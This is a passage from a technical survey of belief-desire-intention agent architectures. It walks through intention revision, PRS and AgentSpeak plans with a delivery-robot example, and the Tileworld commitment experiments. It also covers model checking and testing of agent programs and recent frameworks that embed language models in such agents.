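2. It combines traces for different goals into *interleavings*, which are single schedules that mix their steps.
3. It discards interleavings that it can't execute and ranks the rest by preference.
4. It commits to a most preferred one.

Leask proves that GROVE is weakly rational in Grant and colleagues' sense. The proof doesn't cover A5, the condition on maximum benefit. GROVE has its own standard for the best choice, a preference ordering over executions. It also restricts executions more than Harland and colleagues' earlier rules for managing goals from adoption to completion.

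Two plans of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in more than five trillion. Leask therefore adds a bounded version that considers only a sample of the possible executions, and gives conditions under which this version still commits to a rational execution.

Comparing future executions also gives an agent some reason to continue what it has started. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway up the stairs when someone repairs the lift. Finishing the climb costs 4, while going back down and taking the lift costs perhaps 8. In Grant and colleagues' structure, the stairs still cost 8 and the lift 4 unless someone updates the costs, so the robot turns round. But past effort carries no extra weight in GROVE, and Leask holds that an agent should abandon an intention on which it has made progress if an incompatible alternative is preferable overall.

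### Choosing again at every change

Bratman thought that intentions should resist reconsideration, partly because deliberation takes time. Agents that follow Grant and colleagues' postulates don't save this time, because their old intentions don't narrow the search for new ones and matter only when two sets of intentions are equally good. Grant and colleagues place their model somewhere between Bratman's view and decision theory, which Martha Pollack had described as "continual optimisation".

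One defence is that A5 sets a standard for intentions but doesn't specify how often an agent should check them against it. The model includes a term, *belief rational*, for an agent that has consistent beliefs but may not have adjusted its intentions yet. A designer could let an agent stay in that state for a while, but the postulates don't specify how long, because every revision they describe ends with a set of intentions that satisfies A5.

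The reasons they give for parsimony also support a stronger requirement. They argue that small changes make an agent more predictable to others and let everyone keep using what they know of the old plans. If these advantages are worth anything, they should sometimes outweigh a small gain. Yet when the lift breaks, the delivery robot drops the returned parcel to gain 1, even if a colleague has arranged her afternoon around receiving it. The designer can't include these advantages directly in v or c, because neither depends on the robot's previous intentions, so the robot would need a separate desire to keep its arrangements.

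Russell and Wefald's model of reasoning under limited resources, which Leask reviews, suggests a compromise in which an agent deliberates only when it expects the improvement in its intentions to outweigh the time spent finding it. After the lift breaks, adding the stairs to the remaining intention raises the robot's benefit from −1 to 3, and dropping the intention for the returned parcel then raises it to 4. If the time spent on each decision reduces the benefit by 2, the robot should look for another way to deliver but not reconsider the intention for the returned parcel. It can't know these gains exactly before it deliberates, so it has to estimate them.

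Agents that constantly re-select their intentions face a further problem when they respond to one another. Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Intentions in Equilibrium*, call a group's intentions *Nash stable* if no member, given its own beliefs, could do better by changing only its own intentions. Some groups have no stable intentions. Suppose Alice wants to go to the pub unless Bob will be there, and Bob wants to go only if Alice will. If she decides to go, so does he, and she changes her mind. He then decides to stay at home too, which makes her want to go again. If both choose afresh whenever the other's intentions change, they never settle. If Alice commits to going, Bob will go too, which she doesn't want, but both can then plan the rest of the evening.

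## PRS and AgentSpeak: BDI agents as running programs

Agents that choose their intentions afresh after every change, as Grant and colleagues' do, lose the time that Bratman thought intentions should save. Bratman had already worked on this problem with David Israel and Martha Pollack of SRI International, a research institute in California. Their paper *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) sketches an agent whose existing plans limit what it has to think about. Programmers at SRI were building a working system, PRS, along similar lines, and it later led to a small programming language called AgentSpeak.

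### A filter and a way round it

The 1988 architecture stores beliefs, desires and intentions, and groups the intentions into plans. It also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions achieve which results. A recipe becomes a plan only when the agent adopts it.

New options come from two components. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans. An opportunity analyser proposes options when something in the environment changes, whether or not they serve any existing plan. A *compatibility filter* then checks every option against the agent's plans. The agent weighs the options that pass and adopts the ones it prefers.

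The filter depends on how much of a plan the agent has already settled. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book, but she can plan to buy the book and leave the method of payment open.

The filter saves time only if it runs much faster than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only whether two actions overlap in time or place, which a program can often do quickly. They also accept imperfect filters. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible options.

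A strict filter would commit the agent to its plans no matter what happened. The architecture therefore has a *filter override*, a list of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. The agent is *cautious* when an incompatible option triggers the override and *bold* when it doesn't. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie arrives at a faulty terminal with a new picture tube, intending to replace the old one.

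| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result of deliberating | Does her policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | yes | she turns it up, which is far cheaper | yes |
| The old tube is repairable | yes | she repairs it, which is slightly better but not worth the time spent deciding | no |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | yes | she replaces it as planned | no |
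| A spare tube, worse than hers | no | she would have used her own | yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers | no | she would have switched, at little cost in time | no |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers | no | she would have switched, but missed more important work | yes |

In the last case Rosie is right to use the worse tube, because finding out which was better would have taken more effort than the difference was worth. A good override makes the unfavorable cases rare but can't eliminate them. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent able to deliberate only when this would lead to a worthwhile change wouldn't need to deliberate at all. It could adopt the new option whenever it was about to deliberate.

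### The Procedural Reasoning System

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) implemented a similar division of labour in a running program. Georgeff and Ingrand's *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* describes a version that handled faults in the thrusters that controlled the space shuttle's attitude. Astronauts dealt with such faults by following written procedures, and PRS stored procedures of this kind as plans.

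PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a library of plans and a structure containing its current intentions. Each plan has a body, which lists the subgoals to achieve, and an invocation condition, which describes the goals or changes in belief that make the plan relevant. An intention is a stack of plans. The plan at the bottom is the one the system originally adopted, and each plan above it serves a subgoal of the plan below.

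The interpreter finds relevant plans by matching patterns, without drawing further conclusions from its beliefs. This keeps its reaction time within a known limit. Suppose that one basic action takes at most p seconds, that at most n events arrive per second, and that finding the plans for one event takes t seconds. If a cycle lasts R seconds, up to nR events arrive during it, so R = p + nRt, which gives R = p/(1 − nt). With p and t both a tenth of a second and five events per second, the system notices every event within 0.2 seconds. At nine events per second the limit rises to one second, and at ten the system can no longer keep up.

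*Metalevel* plans handle more elaborate reasoning about the system's own beliefs, goals and intentions. They can choose between several relevant plans, reorder intentions or work out how much time is left for thinking. Georgeff and Ingrand compare the fixed interpreter to the 1988 filter and the metalevel plans to its override. The system is cautious if metalevel plans run often and bold if they rarely do. It can interrupt them like any other plan, so it can still detect an alarm during a long deliberation.

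Once PRS has chosen a way to achieve a goal, such as achieving three subgoals in order, it keeps to it even if circumstances change and another way becomes better, unless a metalevel plan intervenes. Existing intentions can also delay new tasks. If someone asks for a pressure reading while PRS is checking whether the pressure sensor is faulty, it puts off the request until it has finished the check.

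When a plan fails, PRS tries others until it believes that the goal is true, whether or not PRS made it so, or that it can't readily achieve the goal. Georgeff and Ingrand think a system rarely knows enough to prove a goal impossible, so they reject Cohen and Levesque's impossibility rule as the main ground for giving up. Instead, PRS by default tries each applicable instance of a plan once and drops the goal if none works. A second attempt might succeed, but the system usually can't predict whether it will, and a rival system that kept repeating failed methods risked never stopping.

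Georgeff and Ingrand tested PRS on a simulator, where it detected and recovered from most of the possible faults, including leaks and failed jets. They attribute its success partly to the quality of its procedure library, since a system with many good procedures needs to do very little planning.

### The AgentSpeak interpreter

Rao and Georgeff (1995) described the cycle of such systems abstractly. The agent generates options, chooses among them, updates its intentions, acts, collects new events, and drops whatever it has achieved or now considers impossible. In 1996 Rao reduced the main features of PRS to a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak(L), now usually called AgentSpeak. Its best-known interpreter, Jason, extends the language and runs on Java.

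A plan in AgentSpeak has three parts, written `trigger : context <- body`. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. The context is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body is a list of steps, which may be actions, changes to the agent's beliefs, or subgoals. A plus sign before a belief means that the agent has just acquired it, and an exclamation mark introduces a goal.

In each cycle, the interpreter does the following:

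1. It receives information from the agent's sensors and updates the belief base.
2. It selects one event from a queue.
3. It finds the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches the event.
4. It keeps the *applicable* ones, those whose context follows from the agent's current beliefs.
5. It chooses one of these. If the event is a subgoal of an existing intention, the plan goes on top of that intention's stack. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention.
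6. It selects one intention and executes the next step of its topmost plan.

AgentSpeak does not specify how to select the event, the plan or the intention. By default, Jason takes events in the order they arrive, uses the first applicable plan in the program, and gives each intention a turn, but a designer can replace all three rules.

This cycle has no compatibility filter. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the general BDI process as one where an agent generates desires and then filters them into a consistent set of intentions. The AgentSpeak interpreter checks each plan's context against the agent's beliefs but doesn't check the plan against the agent's other intentions. Programmers usually write the plans in advance, so they also have to anticipate conflicts between intentions.

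### A delivery that fails once

The delivery robot needs one initial belief, that the lift works, and five plans. The labels on the left are only for reference.

```
     lift_ok.

D1   +order(P, F) : true        <- !delivered(P, F).
D2   +!delivered(P, F) : true   <- !at_door(F); ring_bell; hand_over(P).

R1   +!at_door(F) : lift_ok     <- take_lift(F).
R2   +!at_door(F) : true        <- climb_stairs(F).
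R3   -!at_door(F) : lift_ok     <- -lift_ok; !at_door(F).
```

P stands for any parcel and F for any flat. R3 triggers when the goal to reach the door fails. Its body deletes the belief that the lift works and sets the same goal again. In the run below, an order arrives for flat 7 and the lift is broken, but the robot believes it works.

| Cycle | Event | Applicable plans | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
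| 1 | new belief: order for flat 7 | D1 | set the goal of delivering the parcel |
| 2 | new goal: deliver the parcel | D2 | set the goal of reaching the door |
| 3 | new goal: reach the door | R1 and R2, of which it takes R1 | take the lift, which fails |
| 4 | failed goal: reach the door | R3 | delete `lift_ok` |
| 5 | lost belief: `lift_ok` | none | set the goal of reaching the door again |
| 6 | new goal: reach the door | R2 | climb the stairs |
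| 7 | none | none | ring the bell |
| 8 | none | none | hand over the parcel |

In cycle 6, R1 is still relevant but no longer applicable. After cycle 6, the robot has reached the door, so the plans for getting there disappear from the stack and D2 continues with its next step.

The robot recovers only because R3 is in the program. If R3 didn't delete `lift_ok`, Jason would choose R1 again and the robot would keep trying the broken lift. PRS would have tried the stairs without a plan like R3, because it tries every applicable instance once. If the stairs are blocked too, R3 doesn't apply, because the robot no longer believes the lift works. The whole intention then fails and disappears. The robot may still believe there is an order for flat 7, but D1 responds only to the arrival of an order, so nothing makes the robot try again when someone repairs the lift.

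Unlike the belief and desire sets of the logics, the stack distinguishes a means from a side effect. The goal of reaching the door sits above the plan for delivering the parcel, so the program records that the robot is going to the door in order to deliver. If the robot abandons the delivery, it also abandons the trip to the door. Waking the resident is a side effect and does not appear in the stack. If she sleeps through the bell and a neighbour takes the parcel, no step has failed, so the robot has no reason to ring again.

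But the interpreter makes only limited use of this record. If the student started climbing the dormitory wall, the interpreter would stack the climb on top of her plan for getting in. If someone then opened the door, it would continue the climb unless her program had a plan for that event.

### What happened to the desire set

The robot's program has a belief base and a stack of plans, but no list of desires. The goal `!delivered(p1, flat7)` is an event that calls a plan, much as a line in an ordinary program calls a procedure. Researchers therefore call such goals *procedural*. If the plan finishes without an error, the interpreter treats the goal as achieved without checking whether the parcel has arrived, so a delivery plan with an empty body would always succeed.

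None of the realism conditions from the logics applies here, because no desire set exists for them to constrain. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can't have something as an achievement goal if it believes that it is already true. An AgentSpeak agent can. If the robot is already standing outside flat 7 when D2 calls for it to reach that door, it takes the lift anyway, unless the programmer adds a plan for that case:

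```
R0   +!at_door(F) : at(F)       <- true.
```

If this plan is placed before R1, it does nothing when the robot believes that it is already there. If the porter delivers the parcel while the robot is on the stairs, the robot still goes on to ring the bell. PRS would drop the goal once it believed the parcel had arrived, whoever delivered it.

Nothing prevents conflicting goals either. Suppose orders for flats 7 and 2 arrive together. The interpreter creates two intentions and alternates between them. The robot goes to flat 7 for the first order and then to flat 2 for the second. The interpreter then returns to the first intention, whose next step is to ring the bell, so the robot rings at flat 2. Every action succeeds and the program reports no failure, but the resident of flat 2 ends up with two parcels and the resident of flat 7 with none.

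The robot can have both deliveries as goals for the same afternoon. Overlap between the belief and goal sets would have ruled out only having both flats as destinations at the same moment, since the robot can't be in two places at once. The mix-up comes from the order of the steps. Jason lets a programmer prevent it by marking a plan as atomic, so that no other intention runs until the plan has finished, but an atomic delivery also delays the robot's response to an emergency.

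The quiet-delivery robot shows the same shift from desires to instructions. A programmer can give D2 the context `not asleep(F)`, so that the robot doesn't start a delivery to a sleeping resident. In AgentSpeak, this `not` means that the robot doesn't believe the resident is asleep, so it starts the delivery even if it doesn't know whether she is. The desire for quiet has become a condition for using one plan. It doesn't lead the robot to look for a quieter way in, and other plans need not include it.

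### Goals as formulas in GOAL

Some agent languages keep a separate list of *declarative* goals, which are formulas describing what the agent wants to be true. GOAL, associated mainly with Koen Hindriks, is the clearest example. A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, and its program consists of rules for choosing the next action based on their contents. A rule might have the robot take the lift if it wants a parcel to be at a flat on another floor and believes that the lift works.

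GOAL restores some of the earlier conditions. The agent's beliefs must be consistent, each goal must be consistent on its own, and the goal base may not contain anything the agent already believes. When the robot comes to believe that the parcel is at flat 7, the interpreter removes the goal of getting it there, even if someone else carried it up. Otherwise the goal stays until the program explicitly drops it. By default, a GOAL agent's behavior is close to Rao and Georgeff's blind commitment.

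Two goals may still contradict each other. The robot can have separate goals of being at flat 7 and being at flat 2, because it can achieve them at different times, but it can't have the single goal of being at both at once. In the static model, by contrast, an agent that desired each of two things also desired both together. GOAL doesn't automatically check that the agent considers its goals achievable, so it doesn't include Sadek's overlap condition.

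The side-effect problem can return through the agent's general knowledge. GOAL lets a programmer store definitions and general facts in a knowledge base, which the interpreter uses to draw conclusions from both beliefs and goals. Suppose the programmer stores the rule that a resident is awake whenever the robot has delivered a parcel to her. If the robot has the delivery as a goal, a query about whether her being awake is also a goal will succeed, and a rule for waking residents could then fire. Leaving the delivery rule out of the knowledge base avoids this, but then the robot can't use it to predict the consequences of a delivery.

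Declarative goals let an agent notice that it has succeeded, but they don't specify what it should do next. PRS combined declarative goals, which were conditions on the world, with plans that supplied the steps. In AgentSpeak, a programmer can imitate this by writing a plan that ends by checking whether the result is true and sets the goal again if it isn't.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

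Whether an agent should be bold or cautious depends on how fast its surroundings change and how long the agent takes to think. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated environment, the Tileworld, in which researchers could vary both. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear, so a plan may become worthless before the agent finishes carrying it out.

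Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld testbed. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score available in that run. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps of a plan it carried out before planning again, which they called its boldness. The boldest agents finished every plan they started, and the most cautious reconsidered after each step.

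All agents became less effective as the world changed faster. When planning took a long time, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent too much time planning. When planning was quick and the world changed rapidly, cautious agents did better because they stopped pursuing holes that had disappeared and took advantage of new ones. Bold agents improved if they replanned when their target disappeared but otherwise kept to their plans.

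A calculation with the delivery robot shows why. Suppose each recipient is ten steps away and has a 10% chance of leaving the building in each unit of time. Another order, also ten steps away, is always waiting. A bold robot plans once and walks to the door even if the recipient has gone. A cautious robot plans before every step. A third robot plans once but turns to the next order as soon as it hears that the recipient has left, and noticing this takes no time.

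| Robot | Deliveries in 100 units of time, planning takes no time | Deliveries if each plan takes one unit |
|---|---|---|
| bold | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| cautious | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| bold, but reacts when the recipient leaves | 5.4 | 4.6 |

If planning takes no time, the cautious robot makes about 50% more deliveries than the bold one. If each plan takes as long as a step, the cautious robot needs twenty units of time to reach the door, and most recipients leave before it gets there. The third robot corresponds to a strict filter with a well-chosen override. It does well because the event it reacts to is easy to detect and nearly always matters.

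In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. The original environment gave agents little to deliberate about, because their only goal was to fill holes and each hole was worth the same however they filled it. In the new version, tiles and holes had shapes, and agents earned more points for filling a hole with matching tiles. Agents could also stockpile tiles, and they had to refuel, with heavier loads of tiles using more fuel.

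Pollack compared fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. More committed agents were generally more effective, but beyond a certain point further commitment didn't help. Among the least committed agents, reconsidering even more often did no further harm.

The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was small in the slowest worlds, rose to roughly 0.11 on the normalised effectiveness scale as the world changed faster, and then fell. It was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In slow worlds, agents have time to think and few new options to think about. As the world speeds up, filtering saves more valuable time but also makes the agent miss more valuable opportunities. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

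Unlike Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents, Pollack's never outperformed the committed ones. But her main experiment didn't vary planning time separately, so it doesn't show what would happen if reasoning were nearly instantaneous. The most committed agent also reconsidered occasionally. Both experiments support filtering as a policy for agents that think slowly relative to their surroundings. A designer couldn't transfer a setting from either one to a delivery robot, because the best degree of commitment depends on planning time, the rate of change and how much a missed opportunity matters in that building.

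### Model checking agent programs

A program such as the delivery robot's can go wrong in ways that a reader of the code easily misses, like the two parcels at flat 2. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed a model checker that runs the agent program itself. The interpreter for the agent language runs on a special Java virtual machine, which goes back to each point where the run could have continued differently and tries the alternatives. The properties it checks can involve the agent's beliefs, goals and actions at different times. To evaluate "the robot believes that it is at flat 7", the checker looks in the robot's belief base. The designer therefore doesn't need separate automata for the agent's attitudes, as in La Torre and Parlato's method.

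A useful property to check is that whenever the robot rings the bell for an order, it believes it is at the flat named in that order. If the robot updates its beliefs about its location correctly, the checker finds the run with two orders and reports the steps that lead to the wrong door. Making D2 atomic removes that run.

The environment is harder to handle than the program. A checker can't run a real building, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues let the agent receive arbitrary combinations of sensor reports and check its decisions under all of them. Ten yes-or-no reports give 1,024 combinations at each step. Excluding combinations the designer believes can't occur makes the check faster, but the result then depends on the designer being right.

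Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, consider whether the plans in an agent's library are good enough for its task. They object that logics such as Rao and Georgeff's don't represent plan libraries and are too weak to express what agents are able to do. They start from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A can guarantee φ whatever the other agents do.

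ATL covers every physically possible strategy, including ones the agents' programs would never follow. Yadav and Sardina therefore add two labels to the operator. One assigns sets of plans to some of the agents, and the other assigns them goals. Each of these agents may use only strategies that result from carrying out its plans to pursue its goals, given its beliefs. The other agents can do anything the rules of the environment allow.

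One example is a game with three locations in a row. An enemy starts at A, the agent at the depot B, and the gold is at C. The agent wins if it is at the depot with the gold. It has separate sets of plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it. Without the plans for picking up gold, it can't guarantee a win, even though the rules allow it to pick the gold up. A formula can express this comparison: if any possible strategy would let the agents achieve φ, then they can also achieve it with the plans and goals they have. When the formula is false, the task is possible, but the programmer hasn't given the agents the plans or goals they need.

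The logic covers only single-action plans, like those in GOAL. D2 has a subgoal and two actions, so it would first have to be split into separate plans whose contexts make them run in the right order.

### How many runs a tester would need

Testing doesn't require a formal model, but Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield argued that nobody could test a typical BDI program exhaustively. They counted the possible runs of goal-plan trees like those in GROVE.

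In one of their examples, every goal has two applicable plans. Each plan at the lowest level contains one action. Every other plan contains two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them. With three levels of goals, the tree has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. The agent may try a goal's two plans in either order, and if the first fails, it tries the other.

Starting at the bottom, the counts are as follows:

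1. A lowest-level goal can succeed in four ways. Either plan may come first and work, or either may come first and fail before the other works. The goal can fail in two ways, since both plans must fail, in either order.
2. A plan with two such subgoals succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at its first action (1 way), its first subgoal (2), its middle action (4), its second subgoal (4 × 2 = 8) or its last action (16). That makes 31 ways.
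3. A goal with two such plans succeeds in 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 ways and fails in 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways.
4. Repeating the last two steps for the top level gives about 6.3 trillion successful runs and 18.2 trillion failed ones.

If a failed plan caused its goal to fail, the same tree would have only 128 successful runs and 614 failed ones. Nearly all the complexity therefore comes from recovering from failed plans, which is what makes BDI agents robust. The count also covers only one top-level goal, and an agent that interleaves two has many more possible runs.

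Testing may still be feasible despite the number of runs. Ordinary programs with loops and branches also have far more paths than anyone could test, and testers usually aim for less than covering every path. Winikoff later examined a criterion that requires tests to cover each branch at least once, and found that it needs far fewer tests than covering every path. In the tree above, each of the 62 actions can succeed or fail, so 124 well-chosen runs are enough to see both outcomes of each. Fewer may be enough, since one run covers many actions.

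These runs would catch a mistake that appears whenever a particular action fails. They could miss one that depends on a combination of events. For example, a robot might put the parcel down when the lift fails, then take the stairs without picking it up again. The runs would miss this unless a test included both events in that order and then checked what the robot handed over. The mistake with the two parcels at flat 2 also depends on a combination, because each delivery works on its own. Model checking can find such combinations if the program is small enough for the checker to finish.

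### What a proof about the program leaves unproved

Suppose a checker proves that the robot rings a bell only when it believes it is at the right flat. The proof concerns the robot's belief base. If the lift stops at the wrong floor and the robot updates its believed location from the button it pressed, it will ring at the wrong flat and still satisfy the property. To conclude that it always rings at the right flat, a designer must also know that the robot's beliefs about its location are true. Whether they are true depends on the sensors and the building, so the evidence has to come from trials or engineering data.

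Properties about eventual success need even stronger assumptions. If any action can fail in the model, the checker can't prove that the robot will ever deliver a parcel, because in some runs both the lift and the stairs fail. With the assumption that the stairs always work, the checker may prove that every order ends in a delivery, but the result doesn't apply on a day when the stairs are closed. Rao and Georgeff's theorem about single-minded agents had the same limitation.

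The proof also holds only if the interpreter and the actions behave as the model describes. The program treats `hand_over(P)` as a single step that either succeeds or fails, but the robot may release the parcel before the resident has taken hold of it, and its gripper will report success. The proof applies only to the plans the checker examined, so if a programmer or a language model adds a plan while the robot is in service, someone has to run the check again.

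## Language models inside belief-desire-intention agents

The AgentSpeak robot gave up when the lift and the stairs were both blocked, because its programmer hadn't written a third plan. It also couldn't have used a resident's handwritten note, since its beliefs are symbols that the programmer chose in advance. A language model might supply the missing plan or interpret the note. According to Agiollo and Omicini, researchers now propose dozens of frameworks a year that combine BDI agents with machine learning.

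How much of the older BDI theory applies to an agent that contains a language model depends on which component makes the decisions. In one design, a BDI program makes them and uses the language model for particular tasks, such as interpreting a message or drafting a plan. In the other, the language model makes the decisions, and the agent's "beliefs", "goals" and "intentions" are pieces of text that the model reads and writes.

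### Testing a plan's condition in plain English

NatBDI is an example of the first design. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, keep AgentSpeak's three-part plans but write them as English sentences. A plan for the delivery robot might look like this:

```
IF your task is to reach flat 7
CONSIDERING you are in the lobby
    AND the lift is working
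THEN:
take the lift to the third floor,
PLAN TO find the door of flat 7
```

The words "PLAN TO" mark a subgoal, which goes on a stack as in AgentSpeak. The agent's cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a description of its surroundings and splits it into sentences. These sentences become its beliefs and replace all its earlier ones.
2. It looks up the plans for its current goal.
3. An *entailment model*, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each condition of a plan with each belief.
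4. The plan is applicable if every condition follows from at least one belief.
5. If no plan is applicable, a fallback policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses a single action.

The fourth step differs from checking logical consequence. The entailment model classifies a belief as entailing a condition, contradicting it or doing neither, but NatBDI treats the last two results alike. Suppose one notice in the lobby says "the lift is working" and another says "the lift is out of order". The first makes the plan applicable, and the second doesn't change that. The agent also can't combine beliefs. If it reads that the lift works when the green light is on, and separately that the green light is on, it can't conclude that the lift is working, because neither sentence implies this on its own.

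Entailment between English sentences is also looser than in logic. In an example from Ichida and colleagues, the statement that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow is taken to entail that some companies in the poll *reported* rising costs. Most readers would accept this, although a company can see its costs grow without reporting it.

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment that simulates school science experiments. The agent had to find a non-living thing and put it in a given container, and, in a harder task, melt a substance. The highest possible score was 1.

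| Task | Number of plans | Score from plans | Score from fallback policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Find | 15 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The plans clearly helped, but they contained much of the solution. Ichida and colleagues based them on worked solutions from ScienceWorld's developers, and searched for nearly optimal routes to generate further plans for moving between rooms. The experiment therefore shows that a few good instructions can outperform a poorly trained policy, but it doesn't compare plans in English with the same plans in AgentSpeak. The agent also failed some versions of the melting task because no plan covered them, for example when the stove was broken.

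A second experiment kept all the plans and changed only the entailment model. On a standard entailment test, the middle-sized of three models scored 84.6% and the largest scored 90.8%. The agent scored 0.33 on the melting task with the middle-sized model and 0.67 with the largest. One wrong judgement can make the agent select an irrelevant plan or find no plan at all, and the rest of the task then fails. If a task needs six plan choices and each is right 90% of the time, all six are right 53% of the time.

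### Translating messages for a Jason agent

Unlike NatBDI, which needs its own interpreter, ChatBDI works with existing Jason agents without changing their source code. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando explain in *Let Me Talk to You!* that ChatBDI adds a translator agent to the system. Jason agents can send each other plans as messages, and the translator uses this feature to give every other agent new plans. These plans let an agent list its own plans, report the vocabulary of its program, and reply when it can't handle a message.

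Suppose a resident types "the lift is working again". The translator then does the following:

1. It asks the robot for its vocabulary, which includes its beliefs and the triggers and conditions of its plans.
2. It converts the sentence and each vocabulary item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the item closest to the sentence. Here that should be `lift_ok`. If nothing is close enough, it tells the resident that it hasn't understood.
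3. A language model classifies the message as telling the robot something, asking it something or requesting an action.
4. A language model adapts the chosen item to the sentence, for instance by filling in a flat number or a time.
5. The robot receives an ordinary Jason message. If the message tells it something, it gains a belief, and if the message requests an action, it gains a goal.

The translator also turns the robot's messages into English. A resident can ask how the robot would handle a particular event. The robot sends back the plan it would use, and the language model describes it. In one demonstration, a person joined an auction among software agents, typed two bids and won with the second.

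Gatti and colleagues tested the translation into Jason's format on 229 sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking and car control. They ran the language models on a laptop.

| What the translator had to get right | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest vocabulary item | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Type of message | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Type and exact content together | 17.5% | |

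The last two figures are low partly because the marking was strict. A wrong capital letter or quotation mark counts as an error, and Gatti and colleagues think simple post-processing could often repair such mistakes, although other mistakes are harder to spot. But the test was easier than real use because the step that wrote the content received vocabulary items with the correct name, so it didn't inherit errors from the first step. The test included only telling and two kinds of asking, so it doesn't show how often ChatBDI would misinterpret a request for action. Such misinterpretations matter more for a robot because a request for action gives it a new goal.

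Larger models would probably do better, and a narrower system might too. Gatti and colleagues concede that an earlier framework for Jason agents is more reliable in specialised domains such as allocating hospital beds, but it needs separate training data for each domain.

A language model can also write plans for a program that otherwise stays in control. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) extend AgentSpeak with plan generation and compare the plans that different language models produce. If the lift and the stairs are both blocked, the model might write a plan for the agent to ask the porter to carry the parcel up. The interpreter can then run that plan like any other, even though the agent's programmer has never seen it.

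### Beliefs, goals and intentions as text

In the second design, the agent's beliefs are harder to change. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older knowledge-based systems, which had an operation called Tell for adding a fact permanently. A language model has no real equivalent. If a user writes that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this for the rest of the session, but not with the next user. Retraining the model could make the change last, but is much more expensive. Within a session, the old and new statements may both remain in the text, whereas the AgentSpeak robot no longer holds the belief `lift_ok` once it deletes it.

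Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, try to give a language model some of the structure it lacks. They argue that language models contradict themselves and abandon commitments over long tasks, and that small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes thirty steps without an error only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later steps don't correct earlier ones.

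Their agent, developed at the University of Utah, isn't a pure example of the second design, because ordinary code calls the language model in a fixed order and stores the results. But the model writes all the beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. One test question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent goes through seven phases:

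1. **Perceive.** The model writes abstract beliefs about the type of problem, such as "task requires computing a ratio", along with named values and a goal.
2. **Formalise.** It turns the goal into an intention with a test for success, which is that the agent has a belief named `final_answer`.
3. **Deliberate.** It looks for a stored plan that matches the intention and the abstract beliefs. If there is none, it writes one. Here the plan is to look up Kipchoge's pace, look up the distance, divide, round and answer.
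4. **Execute.** It carries out the steps using web search, a command line and a file reader. Steps that don't depend on each other run in parallel.
5. **Verify.** The code checks the expected result of each step, and the agent plans again if a check fails.
6. **Satisfy.** The code applies the intention's test for success. If the test fails, the agent plans again with whatever beliefs it has gathered, up to a fixed number of cycles.
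7. **Review.** By default, after every three intentions, the model looks at how often each plan has succeeded and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove it.

"Self-aware" refers only to the prompts, which tell the model how later phases will use its output.

The fifth phase is the weak point. About 90% of the expected results have the form "a belief with this name exists", which the code can check by matching text. Lawton and colleagues note that such a check uses no language model and so can't be hallucinated. But it doesn't test whether the value is right, so a belief that gives the speed of light as Kipchoge's pace would pass. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of his pace, and its final answer was about 0.00036 instead of 17.

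Lawton and colleagues also want plans to apply to other questions with the same structure, such as how long a snail would take to cross the Sahara. Their example plan has general conditions, but its steps mention Kipchoge and the Moon, so a question about a snail could match the conditions and lead the agent to look up Kipchoge's marathon pace.

The preliminary evaluation used Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and calculation.

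| Run | Stored plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per question | 0 | 5 (9.4%) |
| One attempt per question | 52 | 5 (9.4%) |
| Up to three attempts, with plans revised after wrong answers | 0 | 7 (13.2%) |

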